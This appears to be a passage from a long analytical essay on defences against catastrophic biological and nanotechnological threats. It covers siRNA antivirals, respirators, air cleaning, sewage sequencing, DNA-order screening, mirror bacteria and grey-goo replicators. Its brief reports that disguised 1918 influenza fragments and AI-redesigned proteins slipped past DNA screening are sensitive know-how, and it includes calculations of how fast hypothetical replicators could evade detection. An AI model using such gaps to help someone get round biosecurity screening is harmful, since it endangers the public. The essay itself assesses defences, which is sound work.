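An siRNA has to get inside infected cells to work. Enzymes quickly destroy bare RNA, which is also too large and too strongly charged to cross a cell's outer membrane. Lipid nanoparticles solve both problems, but most of those injected into the blood end up in the liver, so they are little help against a virus in the lungs. Delivery is easier for mRNA vaccines, because a small number of cells can make enough viral protein to train the immune system. An antiviral siRNA has to reach a large share of the infected cells and keep reaching new ones as the virus spreads. In infected mice, the siRNA's effect generally lasted only 24 to 48 hours, according to *Keeping up with the COVID's*.

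The body can also react badly to the drug, because cells treat double-stranded RNA as a sign of infection. ALN-RSV01 was not chemically modified to avoid this immune reaction, which limited the dose patients could take. One of two healthy volunteers who received 0.5 mg per kg of an earlier Tekmira drug developed cytokine release syndrome, a surge of immune signals that can be fatal. The FDA then barred further tests in healthy people, and the patients in Sierra Leone received a lower dose than the monkeys had.

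Viruses can also escape, since a mutation in the target may stop the guide strand from pairing with it. *Increasing Occurrence of Marburg Virus Outbreaks in Africa* reports that one siRNA saved every guinea pig infected with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, but only 60 percent of those infected with the closely related Ravn virus. The two viruses differed by a single letter in the target.

The usual answer is to aim at parts of the genome that rarely change, or at several parts at once. Suppose an infected person carries N copies of the virus, and a fraction f of them can resist any given siRNA. If resistance to each siRNA arises independently, the expected number of copies that resist k of them is

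N × f^k

An adult has about three litres of plasma, so the Ebola patients in the trial each carried roughly 6.7 trillion copies of the virus. If one copy in 100,000 resists any given siRNA (an invented figure), about 67 million copies would resist one siRNA, 670 would resist two, and most likely none would resist three. Many copies are defective, so the real numbers would be lower. But if toxicity limits the total dose, adding siRNAs means giving less of each.

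### The companies leave, and the liver pays

Large drug companies had invested heavily in RNA interference but were pulling out even before the Ebola trial. Roche abandoned its programme in 2010. Merck bought the siRNA company Sirna for 1.1 billion dollars in 2006 and sold the business to Alnylam for about 175 million in 2014. For a funder, the money going into the field in 2006 was very poor evidence that the technology would soon work.

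Alnylam kept going and, since the drug goes to the liver anyway, targeted diseases that start there. In 2018 the FDA approved patisiran (sold as Onpattro), the first siRNA medicine. It treats hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a faulty protein made mainly in the liver damages the nerves. Instead of using the droplet, most later drugs attach the siRNA to a sugar that liver cells take up. By 2022 regulators had approved four siRNA drugs, all of them injections, according to *Inhaled siRNA Formulations for Respiratory Diseases*.

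Almost none of the difficulties with the antivirals apply to these diseases. The drug targets one of the patient's own genes, and that gene doesn't mutate to escape it. The illness develops over years, so a week's delay hardly matters. Chemists have also had time to modify the RNA so that it provokes less of an immune reaction and lasts for months.

### Covid-19 as a test of speed

The pandemic gave RNA interference the opportunity that Maurer and the other advisers had described, because the virus was new and its sequence was published at the outset. Alnylam, by then experienced and well funded, joined Vir Biotechnology to develop an inhaled drug. By March 2020 Alnylam had made 350 siRNAs against the virus, according to Fierce Biotech (2021). About 100 reduced their target by at least 80 percent in laboratory tests. The company narrowed the field to five based on potency, specificity, ease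 of manufacture and how little the target varied between strains (Akinc, 2020).

The partners chose their candidate on 4 May, 114 days after the sequence was published. Moderna had injected its first volunteer with a vaccine seven weeks earlier. Alnylam (2020) planned to apply around the end of the year for permission to begin a human trial. By then, Britain was already vaccinating the public. In 2021 the partners dropped the drug, citing effective vaccines and other treatments, although much of the world still had little access to either.

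Even a company with an approved siRNA drug, working in its own specialty, expected to need almost a year to reach a first human trial. The company designed the siRNAs quickly, but screening them, developing an inhaled version and testing its safety took as long as they do for other drugs.

*Safety and antiviral activity of inhaled siRNA SNS812* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial of a drug from the Taiwanese company Oneness Biotech. The drug has chemical modifications that ALN-RSV01 lacked, and it targets a part of the Covid-19 virus that rarely changes. The 135 participants, all within three days of their first symptoms, inhaled one of two doses or salt water once a day for a week. The trial mainly tested safety, and the researchers found no harm that they attributed to the drug. On the higher dose, a test for viral protein turned negative after a median of 2.9 days,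 compared with 3.6 on salt water, and the selected symptoms cleared up after 6.1 days, compared with 8.1.

This trial is the best sign so far that an inhaled siRNA can work against a respiratory virus, but it was too small to establish a benefit. Its symptom measure used nine of the 14 symptoms recorded, and the participants were vaccinated, mildly ill and mostly young. Chen and colleagues call for larger trials that include older people and others at high risk. They finished this one in August 2024, more than four and a half years after the virus's sequence became available.

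Some researchers hope to replace siRNA with Cas13, a bacterial CRISPR enzyme that cuts RNA. Like RISC, it uses a guide strand to find its target. In 2021 a team at Georgia Tech and Emory University had rodents inhale mRNA carrying the instructions for a Cas13 enzyme, along with guides against influenza or the Covid-19 virus. The treatment reduced the amount of virus in their lungs. Human cells don't make Cas13, so a drug has to deliver the enzyme or its instructions as well as the guide, which makes delivery harder. The body may also react to a bacterial protein.

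### Success against hepatitis

RNA interference has now succeeded against a viral disease of the liver, the organ where one would expect it to work. Hepatitis delta, the most severe form of chronic viral hepatitis, infects only people who also have hepatitis B, because the delta virus needs the hepatitis B virus's surface protein. Vir's siRNA, elebsiran, acts on the delta virus indirectly by targeting the hepatitis B messenger RNA for that protein. Patients also receive tobevibart, an antibody that binds to the same protein.

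Jennings (2026), in *Elebsiran Plus Tobevibart Suppresses HDV RNA in Phase 3 ECLIPSE 1 Trial*, reported the result on 8 November. Of 124 patients, 83 started monthly injections at once and 41 waited 12 weeks. After 48 weeks of treatment, 44 percent of the first group had both no detectable delta virus and normal levels of a liver enzyme that indicates damage. None of the patients who waited met both criteria at week 12, before their treatment began. The trial therefore compared 48 weeks with the drugs to 12 weeks without them, and everyone knew who was receiving the drugs. Chronic hepatitis delta seldom clears up by itself, so the extra time probably explains little of the difference.

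The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the siRNA, because every treated participant received both drugs. An earlier trial gives some idea. Vir Biotechnology (2026) reported that after 72 weeks the virus was undetectable in 24 of 31 participants on the combination (77 percent) and 17 of 32 on the antibody alone (53 percent).

GSK's bepirovirsen, another hepatitis drug, is easy to confuse with this one but works differently. It is an antisense drug, a single strand that binds to the virus's RNA so that an enzyme called RNase H, rather than RISC, can cut it. Ananthan and Satija's *US FDA approves GSK's hepatitis B drug* reported that the FDA approved it for chronic hepatitis B on 20 October. GSK's *Hibsago (bepirovirsen) Approved in the US* reported that 233 of 1,220 patients (19 percent) still had no detectable virus six months after stopping all treatment, compared with none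 of 614 on placebo. The approval supports the broader idea of attacking viral RNA, but it is not a success for RNA interference.

Both drugs treat chronic infections over months. Neither result suggests that doctors could stop a new respiratory virus that kills within two weeks.

### Naming a winner in advance

Maurer and the other advisers picked RNA interference, which became a new class of medicine, so their forecast did better than most of its kind. But a funder who relied on it for protection against a new virus would have had nothing to use in 2009, 2014 or 2020. The advisers have revised their page since the Covid-19 pandemic and discuss the pandemic there, but they still don't mention mRNA vaccines.

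The proposal to use RNA interference as a rapid antiviral wrongly treated design as the slow step. RNA interference made design very fast, but researchers still had to deliver the drug to the right cells, treat patients early enough and prove that it worked before the epidemic ended. Someone assessing the proposal in 2006 could have seen much of this by asking how many steps would remain once the sequence was known. The same question applies to current promises to design a drug against a new virus in hours with AI.

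Nobody in 2006 could have been sure that mRNA would do better than RNA interference, but money spent on delivery would have been useful whichever succeeded, because lipid nanoparticles carried both patisiran and the mRNA vaccines. The BioShield page's proposal to set specific goals and pay prizes to whoever meets them is better than its choice of technology. For example, a prize for protecting animals from an unfamiliar respiratory virus within 60 days would let competitors choose the method.

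Splitting the funding among siRNA, antisense drugs and Cas13 would reduce the risk of failure less than it seems, because all three have to get RNA or a similar molecule into infected cells and could all fail at that step.

A larger trial of inhaled siRNA in older patients would still be worth funding. So would a trial, prepared in advance, in people who know they have been exposed, such as nurses and patients' families, because they could start treatment before the virus had multiplied much. Until such trials succeed, a plan for surviving an engineered pandemic should assume that no siRNA drug will be ready.

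## Protection that works before a pathogen is identified

Vaccines and antiviral drugs can't help until somebody has found the germ and read its genes. Respirators and air filters remove particles regardless of what they contain, which biosecurity researchers call pathogen-agnostic protection. It matters most where vaccines are least useful, such as against a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill, or an attack with several agents at once. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) adds that buildings can clean their air before anyone detects an outbreak, and that installing the equipment doesn't reveal to an attacker which germs the defenders fear most.

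These measures do little against a germ that travels in food, water or insects. Lerner and colleagues reply that the most contagious diseases tend to be airborne and that people spend about 90 percent of their time indoors.

### Respirators for essential workers

A disposable N95 mask has a good filter, but air leaks in around its edges. An elastomeric respirator has replaceable filters and a rubbery facepiece that seals better. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis in which N95s failed to keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. The paper recommends elastomeric respirators or better.

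*The four pillars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives these respirators a protection factor above 100, which means that less than one particle in 100 gets through. That is optimistic for ordinary use, since OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, assigns half-mask respirators a factor of only 10. Both figures are for particles, so neither measures how many infections a respirator prevents.

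Reusable respirators are inexpensive for the protection they would give a country. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates of $30 to $180 per person for a year of pandemic use, compared with $62.50 to $392.50 for N95s. The difference in how many respirators a country would have to store is much larger. A model in the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) estimates that, in a severe pandemic, health workers would need more than six million disposable respirators for every million people in the population, or slightly more than 10,000 reusable elastomeric ones.

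Walker and colleagues cite a recommendation that the United States stockpile 58 million respirators, enough to protect its essential workers for 150 days. At $50 each, these would cost $2.9 billion, and a respirator for every American would cost about $17 billion. The facepieces can be stored for more than ten years, so the stock for essential workers would cost about $290 million a year, less than half the value of the Moderna contract that the US government cancelled in 2025. Storage and fresh filters would add to this, as would powered respirators for workers who need them, for instance because a beard breaks the seal.

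The usual objection is that a stockpile may expire unused, and governments do lose interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* reports that owners have begun discarding protective equipment bought in 2020. In 2024 the American national stockpile had no ongoing funding for such equipment. The best solution is for hospitals to use the respirators routinely, so that staff already know how to fit and clean them when an emergency comes. About half of the health workers in a 2021 survey preferred reusable respirators to N95s, and their most common complaint was that the reusable ones make it hard to talk. Walker and colleagues propose initially buying 200,000 for about $10 million, which a private funder could afford.

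### Cleaning the air

Engineers measure clean air in equivalent air changes per hour. One change removes or kills as many germs as replacing the room's whole volume with clean air over an hour. If a well-mixed room already gets b changes an hour and equipment adds a, the share of airborne germs that remains is

b / (b + a)

In a room with two air changes per hour, adding six more reduces the concentration of airborne germs to a quarter of its original level. A 90 percent reduction requires 18 extra air changes per hour, because each further reduction of the same size requires more added air changes than the last.

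Filters trap particles. Conventional germicidal lamps shine ultraviolet light across the top of a room, where it damages the genes of germs that drift through, but it burns skin and eyes, so the room needs a high ceiling. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, which allows lamps to shine on the people below. Glycol vapour, familiar from theatre fog, dries germs out. Most of the figures below come from Lerner and colleagues:

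| Method | Air changes an hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open windows | 14–15 in university classrooms | Heating and cooling |
| Home-made filters (a fan taped to filters) | about 7, from two units in 1,000 sq ft with an 8-ft ceiling | under $100 a unit, then $80–90 a year |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | 24 in hospital rooms, against tuberculosis | $900–1,600 a fixture |
| Far-UVC | 35–184 in a test chamber, against bacteria | $10,000–20,000 a year per 1,000 sq ft |
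| Glycol vapour | 9–29 in test chambers | about $250, then $131 a year, per 1,000 cubic ft |

The US had about 97 billion square feet of commercial floor space in 2018, according to the Energy Information Administration. At these prices, far-UVC lamps for half of it would cost at least $485 billion a year. Two home-made filters for every 1,000 square feet would cost under $10 billion to buy and about $8 billion a year to run. The filters would be noisy, take up floor space and need millions of willing builders, and they clean the air far more slowly than the lamps. Still, a funder should want a very good reason to prefer the lamps before their price falls. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, a forum summary of research by the charity Founders Pledge, likewise advises funders not to favour one wavelength.

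Nobody knows how decades of exposure to far-UVC light would affect people. In the only long-term human study that Lerner and colleagues found, six eye doctors spent an average of 6.7 hours a week under far-UVC lamps for a year without harm. Hairless mice, which are prone to skin cancer, showed no obvious skin abnormalities after 66 weeks at much higher doses. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* describes the evidence on skin as fairly robust and the evidence on eyes as much more limited. The lamps also produce ozone, which reacts with household chemicals to form other pollutants.

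One reply is to install the lamps now and switch them on only in an emergency, when a small unknown risk is plainly worth taking. But then they wouldn't protect people before someone notices the disease. Lerner and colleagues suggest a better compromise, which is to use far-UVC in places that people visit briefly and upper-room lamps or filters where they spend the day.

### What happened in care homes

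Air cleaning has performed much better in test chambers than in trials that count infections. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) compared English care homes that received portable filters with homes that carried on as usual. Ninety-one homes completed the trial. Residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections over the winter in homes with filters and 1.04 in the others. The adjusted rate ratio was 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.33, so the filters could have prevented a third of infections or none. Equipping a home for five years would cost about £10,275, and equipping every care home in England would cost about £154 million.

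Two air-quality scientists, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, told CIDRAP News (*Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*) that the purifiers in the nursing-home trial were too weak. Each calculated that the purifiers changed the air only once or twice an hour, while American guidance recommends five. Adding one or two changes an hour to a room that already had two would remove between a third and a half of the airborne germs. The trial had the statistical power to detect a halving of infections, so it could easily have missed the effect of such weak purifiers.

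Marr also took a line in the paper to mean that many filters were switched off, but this seems to be a misreading, since staff reported that the bedroom filters were in use on a median of 97 percent of days. The quiet settings are a better explanation. Hay and colleagues answer that residents would not have tolerated the noise and draught of stronger units, which is a problem for any defence that has to run every day for years.

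Ultraviolet light has done no better so far. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, tested lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes and found a rate ratio of 0.91 (0.77 to 1.09). An unplanned analysis found 12.2 percent fewer infections a week. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, a Danish trial by Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), reported 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections in a home with far-UVC in its common rooms. But only one home had that arrangement, it was not randomly assigned, and a second home that also had lamps in the bedrooms showed a smaller, uncertain drop. More light should not protect people less, so something other than the lamps probably explains much of the difference. The authors' affiliations also include the lamps'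 maker.

*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* is the protocol for a stronger test, which French researchers designed. The trial involves 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some have hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so nobody in the homes can tell which devices work. The trial's second winter was due to end in April 2026.

The US government is spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* announces a $500 million philanthropic fund for air cleaning and for drugs that prevent many respiratory infections at once. Intercept hopes to produce evidence as strong as that from a late-stage drug trial. A trial with at least five added air changes an hour, in schools as well as care homes, would be more useful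 now than thousands more installations.

### Bringing a reproduction number of 4 below 1

Suppose each infected person would infect four others, and transmission falls in proportion to the infectious particles removed. Stopping the epidemic then requires removing more than 75 percent of the particles, because at 75 percent each person still infects one other (4 × 0.25 = 1). Respirators and air cleaning could do this together if each removed slightly more than half of the particles reaching it, since respirators filter what air cleaning leaves behind.

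Perfect use makes this look easy. Let respirators block 90 percent of what a wearer would inhale, as OSHA assumes, and let people wear them for a share w of their exposure. Let air cleaning remove 75 percent of particles in a share c of the places where people infect each other. Intercept wants to exceed 75 percent removal in more than half of such indoor spaces. The reproduction number becomes

4 × (1 − 0.9w) × (1 − 0.75c)

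| Exposure with respirator on | Spaces with clean air | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.93 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.15 |
| 60% | none | 1.84 |
| none | 100% | 1.00 |
| none | 50% | 2.50 |

If respirator use falls from 70 to 60 percent, the epidemic grows again. On these assumptions, the 60 percent compliance in Buterin's story of the 2042 outbreak would prevent growth only if more than about 61 percent of spaces had clean air.

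Respirators reduce transmission more if they also filter exhaled air, but many elastomeric models have an unfiltered exhalation valve. If everyone spent 60 percent of the time wearing a respirator that filters both ways, each infected person would infect about 0.85 others on average, even without air cleaning. If 60 percent of people always wore one and the rest never did, the average would be higher, at about 1.62, because people without respirators would keep infecting each other.

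Homes are the hardest place to protect because few people would wear a respirator there. If 30 percent of transmission happens at home, perfect protection everywhere else still leaves the reproduction number at 1.2. The *Blueprint final report*, which simulated far-UVC in schools, workplaces and leisure venues, found a similar limit. Lamps that were 80 percent effective and covered at least 60 percent of the riskiest space could prevent an influenza-like epidemic. For a virus with a reproduction number of 2.5, even 80 percent coverage did not prevent the epidemic, though it cut the peak by up to about 60 percent.

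Protection that doesn't quite bring the reproduction number below 1 is still valuable. If each round of infection takes a week, a reproduction number of 1.15 means that cases double about every five weeks. At that rate, a vaccine that took 326 days would arrive before most people had caught the disease. Respirators can also keep power and water workers alive and at work even if the epidemic never stops growing. This is the most dependable benefit of these measures because it doesn't require the whole public to cooperate.

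### Finding a germ that nobody is looking for

An ordinary test detects a germ its designers already know. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software then searches them for sequences that look dangerous or become more common from week to week.

Most fragments in sewage come from harmless bacteria, so laboratories have to read a great many. Suppose a virus supplies one fragment in ten million (an invented figure) when 1 percent of a city is infected. Reading a billion fragments would then turn up about 100 from the virus. It would turn up about ten when one person in 1,000 is infected, which is 1,000 people in a city of a million. A disease that doubled weekly and spread silently for ten weeks would cause about 100,000 infections before doctors noticed it. Sewage monitoring could therefore raise the alarm more than six weeks sooner,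 provided that the outbreak was in a monitored city.

Sequencing a billion fragments costs very roughly $1,000, so sequencing that many from each of 100 sites every day would cost around $37 million a year before staff and analysis, which is a low price for six weeks of extra warning.

The best evidence comes from air travellers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks arriving passengers for nasal swabs and also samples waste water from aircraft. Wegrzyn and colleagues reported in 2022 that the swabs had detected one version of the Omicron variant seven days before any other American source, and another 43 days before. But the programme tested the swabs for the Covid-19 virus and sequenced only the positive ones, so it showed that airports are a good place to look, but not that an unknown virus can be detected there. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, has been sequencing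 sewage without choosing a target in advance, but its method has not yet been tested in a new pandemic. Sequencing also protects people only if a government acts on the results, and it would have to act on a few unusual genetic fragments before it could show the public that anyone was ill.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus may need to buy its DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, but it doesn't work against every pathogen, because the software detects only sequences that resemble known dangers.

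Screening DNA orders is also among the cheapest defences, because the nonprofits SecureDNA and IBBIS give the software away. The difficulty is getting every supplier to use it well. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

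An attacker needs only one careless DNA supplier, so voluntary screening by most of the industry leaves much of the risk in place. The United States tied research grants to screening in 2024, but a May 2025 executive order called for a replacement policy within 90 days, and the government missed that deadline. Benchtop machines that print DNA could let buyers avoid suppliers unless the machines also screen what they print. A legal requirement covering both suppliers and machines would probably reduce risk more than better screening software would.

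### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural proteins and DNA each use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned against making one. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell herself before giving it up.

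The immune system recognises and breaks down bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and it might respond only weakly to mirror-image molecules. Many antibiotics also depend on shape. Some antibiotics would probably still work, and chemists could develop others, but nobody could treat every wild animal and crop. The viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror-image bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world.

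The other defences would help only to a limited extent against mirror bacteria. Filters would trap the bacteria and ultraviolet light would damage their DNA, but people can't wear respirators for the rest of their lives, and neither measure would protect a wheat field. Standard sequencing would probably miss the bacteria, because the enzymes used in sequencing can't copy mirror DNA. A sealed shelter would protect its occupants only until they had to leave to grow food.

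The main proposal for mirror bacteria is relinquishment. Adamala and colleagues asked scientists not to try to create them and funders not to pay for such work, but would let research continue on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make good drugs. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss limits, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating such organisms.

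Ting Zhu, whose laboratory builds mirror-image enzymes, questioned this case in *Nature* in 2025. He argued that mirror organisms are a distant prospect, that their risks are very uncertain, and that broad restrictions could stop useful work. Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough digestible food to spread in nature. They may be right, but nobody can safely run an experiment to settle the question.

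Adamala and colleagues estimate that building a mirror cell is at least a decade away, which makes this an unusually good time to stop. Few laboratories could attempt the work, it would take a large investment, and a country that cheated would gain little from an organism that could also infect its own people and crops. It is harder to decide which research to stop, because a tool that made mirror proteins cheaply would help drug makers but would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror cell.

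## Defences against self-replicating nanotechnology

The self-replicating machines that Drexler warned of in 1986 would pose much the same danger as mirror bacteria, which would be living cells with unfamiliar molecules. Both would feed on living matter, copy themselves and have no natural enemies. Drexler thought the machines could easily be too tough and too fast to stop if nobody had prepared. Preparing makes sense only if someone could build such machines and a defence designed before they exist would work against them.

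### From a factory to a free-living machine

In molecular manufacturing, microscopic arms would press reactive molecules onto chosen spots, a process called mechanosynthesis. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, lists Drexler's projections from his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The arms would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom, and each would perform more than a million operations a second. A factory of these arms could build a one-kilogram object in under three hours and double its own capacity about as quickly.

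A nanotechnology factory could not spread in the wild if its arms were fixed in place and it depended on people for power, purified chemicals and instructions. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of the technology, made this argument in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), in which Drexler withdrew part of his earlier warning about self-replicating machines. One such factory could build another without containing any part that can move about, feed itself or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler therefore wanted a ban on free-living replicators, which industry has little reason to build.

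To turn a nanotechnology factory into grey goo, an engineer would have to make it small enough for the wind to carry and able to digest everything from wood to skin. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) concluded that this would take a long, deliberate effort and was highly unlikely to happen by accident. An attacker would also gain little from using grey goo as a weapon, because it would consume the attacker's own country too.

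### Two hours in theory

Freitas nevertheless worked out how fast a successful design could spread. The smallest replicator he thought plausible has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms and needs roughly 100 seconds to build its own mass. If every new part goes to work at once, the total mass after t seconds is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the growth time, in which the mass multiplies by e, or about 2.72. Life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms and is about 23 percent carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of replicators. Starting from a single machine, the replicators would reach that mass after

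100 × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or slightly over two hours. Nearly all the growth comes at the end:

| Time since release | Total mass of replicators |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 grams |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 480 tonnes |
| 2 hours | 32 billion tonnes |
| 2 hours 6 minutes | 1.2 trillion tonnes |

Several obstacles would slow the replicators down. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would take more than three weeks to reach the far side of the planet. Early designs also need more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. But a determined attacker could cut the spreading time to less than an hour by releasing replicators at a million sites. The attacker could also choose a design that needs less sulphur, but would find waste heat much harder to avoid.

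### Why heat makes detection possible

Breaking and remaking chemical bonds releases heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. At that rate, one tonne of replicators with a growth time of 100 seconds would give off a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. The outbreak would reach that mass after about 80 minutes.

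Soon afterwards, the heat would limit the replicators' growth. When they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of all living matter, they would be heating the Earth to an average of about 27 °C. If they kept growing at full speed, they would boil the water in their food and then burn the food. To keep the Earth at 27 °C, they would have to take twice as long over each doubling as over the one before. They would reach 0.001 percent in less than two hours, but the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

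An attacker who wanted to avoid attention would need slower replicators. A simplified version of Freitas's calculation shows how much slower. Processing all 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter at 100 megajoules per kilogram releases 5 × 10^23 joules. In his model, an Earth that is 4 °C warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more into space. Releasing the heat without exceeding that temperature therefore takes

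5 × 10^23 / 10^16 = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 19 months, close to his figure of 20. Freitas chose 4 °C as roughly the smallest rise that climatologists would notice at once. That seems too cautious, because the global average normally changes by only a few tenths of a degree from one year to the next. Replicators slow enough to escape thermal detection would need many years, and plants would partly make up the loss. Freitas estimated that the replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

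The result depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might need only 0.1 megajoules, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency, and he expected machines able to digest every kind of tissue to be especially inefficient.

Seven months at an average of 27 °C would be a global catastrophe, even if defenders detected the outbreak and destroyed every replicator afterwards. The heat would warn them, but what they could do in response would depend on what they had built beforehand.

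### Outbreaks with less warning

Freitas also considered replicators that grow on something other than living matter and attack it later, or starve it of light:

| Scenario | Raw material and energy | Speed | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide on the seabed | Not calculated | Water near the seabed warms by 1 °C |
| Grey lichen | Rock and sunlight | 2.6 years to match the mass of all life | Unfamiliar particles in soil samples |
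| Grey dust | Carbon dioxide and sunlight | 2 days to block out the sun | Sunlight dims by 1 percent |

Grey dust is the most worrying of these. Each machine would be about half a micrometre across, with a growth time of about 46 minutes. The dust would take 1.85 days to dim the sun by 1 percent, which instruments could detect, and only another 3.5 hours to block it completely. The sun-powered machines would then shade one another, so their growth would slow from exponential to steady. Better monitors might detect the dust earlier, but Freitas's general conclusion that defenders would have ample time doesn't hold here.

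He proposes that aircraft or rockets at a million sites each release 88 kilograms of robots that cannot copy themselves. The robots would spread a mesh over the whole planet and let it sink through the air, filtering the entire atmosphere in 24 hours.

Sweeping the atmosphere once a day is probably too slow. Any replicator the sweep missed would have about 40 trillion descendants in 24 hours, so the sweep would have to miss fewer than one replicator in 40 trillion just to stop the cloud from growing back. Freitas also sketches a system with 10,000 times as much mesh, which would filter the atmosphere in about 15 minutes and could miss many more replicators without letting the cloud grow back. Both systems would require a working nanorobot industry and a huge stockpile before the attack began.

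### Active shields and NanoShield

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an "active shield" of tiny machines that would patrol the environment, much as white blood cells patrol the body, and destroy any dangerous replicators they found.

Michael Vassar and Freitas developed the idea in 2006 in the NanoShield proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation. Instruments would monitor for unexplained heat. Defenders would first use a general response that doesn't depend on knowing how the replicator works, then a specific response once they had studied a replicator. Emergency measures would come last. The Lifeboat Foundation still hosts version 0.90.2.13 of the proposal on its website. The proposal opens by saying that biological weapons and new diseases are probably the more immediate danger.

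Vassar and Freitas claim that a constant concentration of defenders can stop exponential growth. A simple model, which is an illustration and not part of their proposal, shows when that would be true. Let R be the number of replicators in a cubic metre and r their growth rate. Let D be the number of defenders there, and a the rate at which one defender finds any particular replicator. Each second the replicators produce rR new machines and the defenders destroy aDR, so the outbreak shrinks if

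aD > r

R has dropped out, so on these assumptions the same defenders could defeat an outbreak of any size. But the model assumes that a defender destroys its target instantly. If each target takes h seconds, during which the defender cannot search for others, the number destroyed each second is

aDR / (1 + ahR)

and the outbreak shrinks only if

R < (aD/r − 1) / (ah)

Suppose r is 0.01, which matches Freitas's growth time of 100 seconds. There are 1,000 defenders, a is 0.00002 and h is 10 seconds (all three invented):

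| Replicators per cubic metre | New each second | Destroyed each second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | Shrinks |
| 1,000 | 10 | 17 | Shrinks |
| 5,000 | 50 | 50 | Balanced |
| 20,000 | 200 | 80 | Grows |

1,000 defenders can destroy at most 100 replicators a second, however many there are, so an outbreak of more than 5,000 grows faster than they can destroy it. An attacker can start above 5,000 by releasing a large batch in one place. NanoShield's claim therefore holds only for small outbreaks.

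According to Freitas's 2000 paper, to hold an outbreak steady, the defenders' mass must be at least the replicators' mass multiplied by the time needed to find and destroy one replicator, divided by τ. If that time is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, the defenders must weigh at least a tenth as much as the replicators. Containing 50 million tonnes of replicators would take at least five million tonnes of defenders, all in the right places.

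### The shield as a danger

Self-replicating defenders could keep up with a large outbreak. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil argues that the shield will ultimately have to replicate itself to cope with increasingly sophisticated goo. He also expects armies to want self-replicating machines and terrorists to get round manufacturers' safeguards. But his solution would itself spread a self-replicating machine across the whole planet, which is what the shield is meant to prevent. Joy had already objected in 2000 that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body.

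Freitas would rather stockpile defenders that cannot replicate. That removes the risk of runaway growth but still leaves a huge system that could malfunction or fall into the wrong hands. He calculated that examining every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10^21 devices. Together they would occupy only 1,000 cubic metres and need about 10 gigawatts of power, or 0.1 percent of what humanity used at the time. Checking a person's cells daily would take about 100 billion devices inside the body.

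The physical quantities are modest, but the political problem is severe. Whoever decided which objects the devices attack would hold power over every living thing. Bostrom's freedom tag would only monitor people, whereas this system could also kill them. A hacker who took control of it would have a weapon that was already built and distributed. The shield would also be vulnerable to a common-cause failure, in which a single software flaw both disabled the defence and started the catastrophe.

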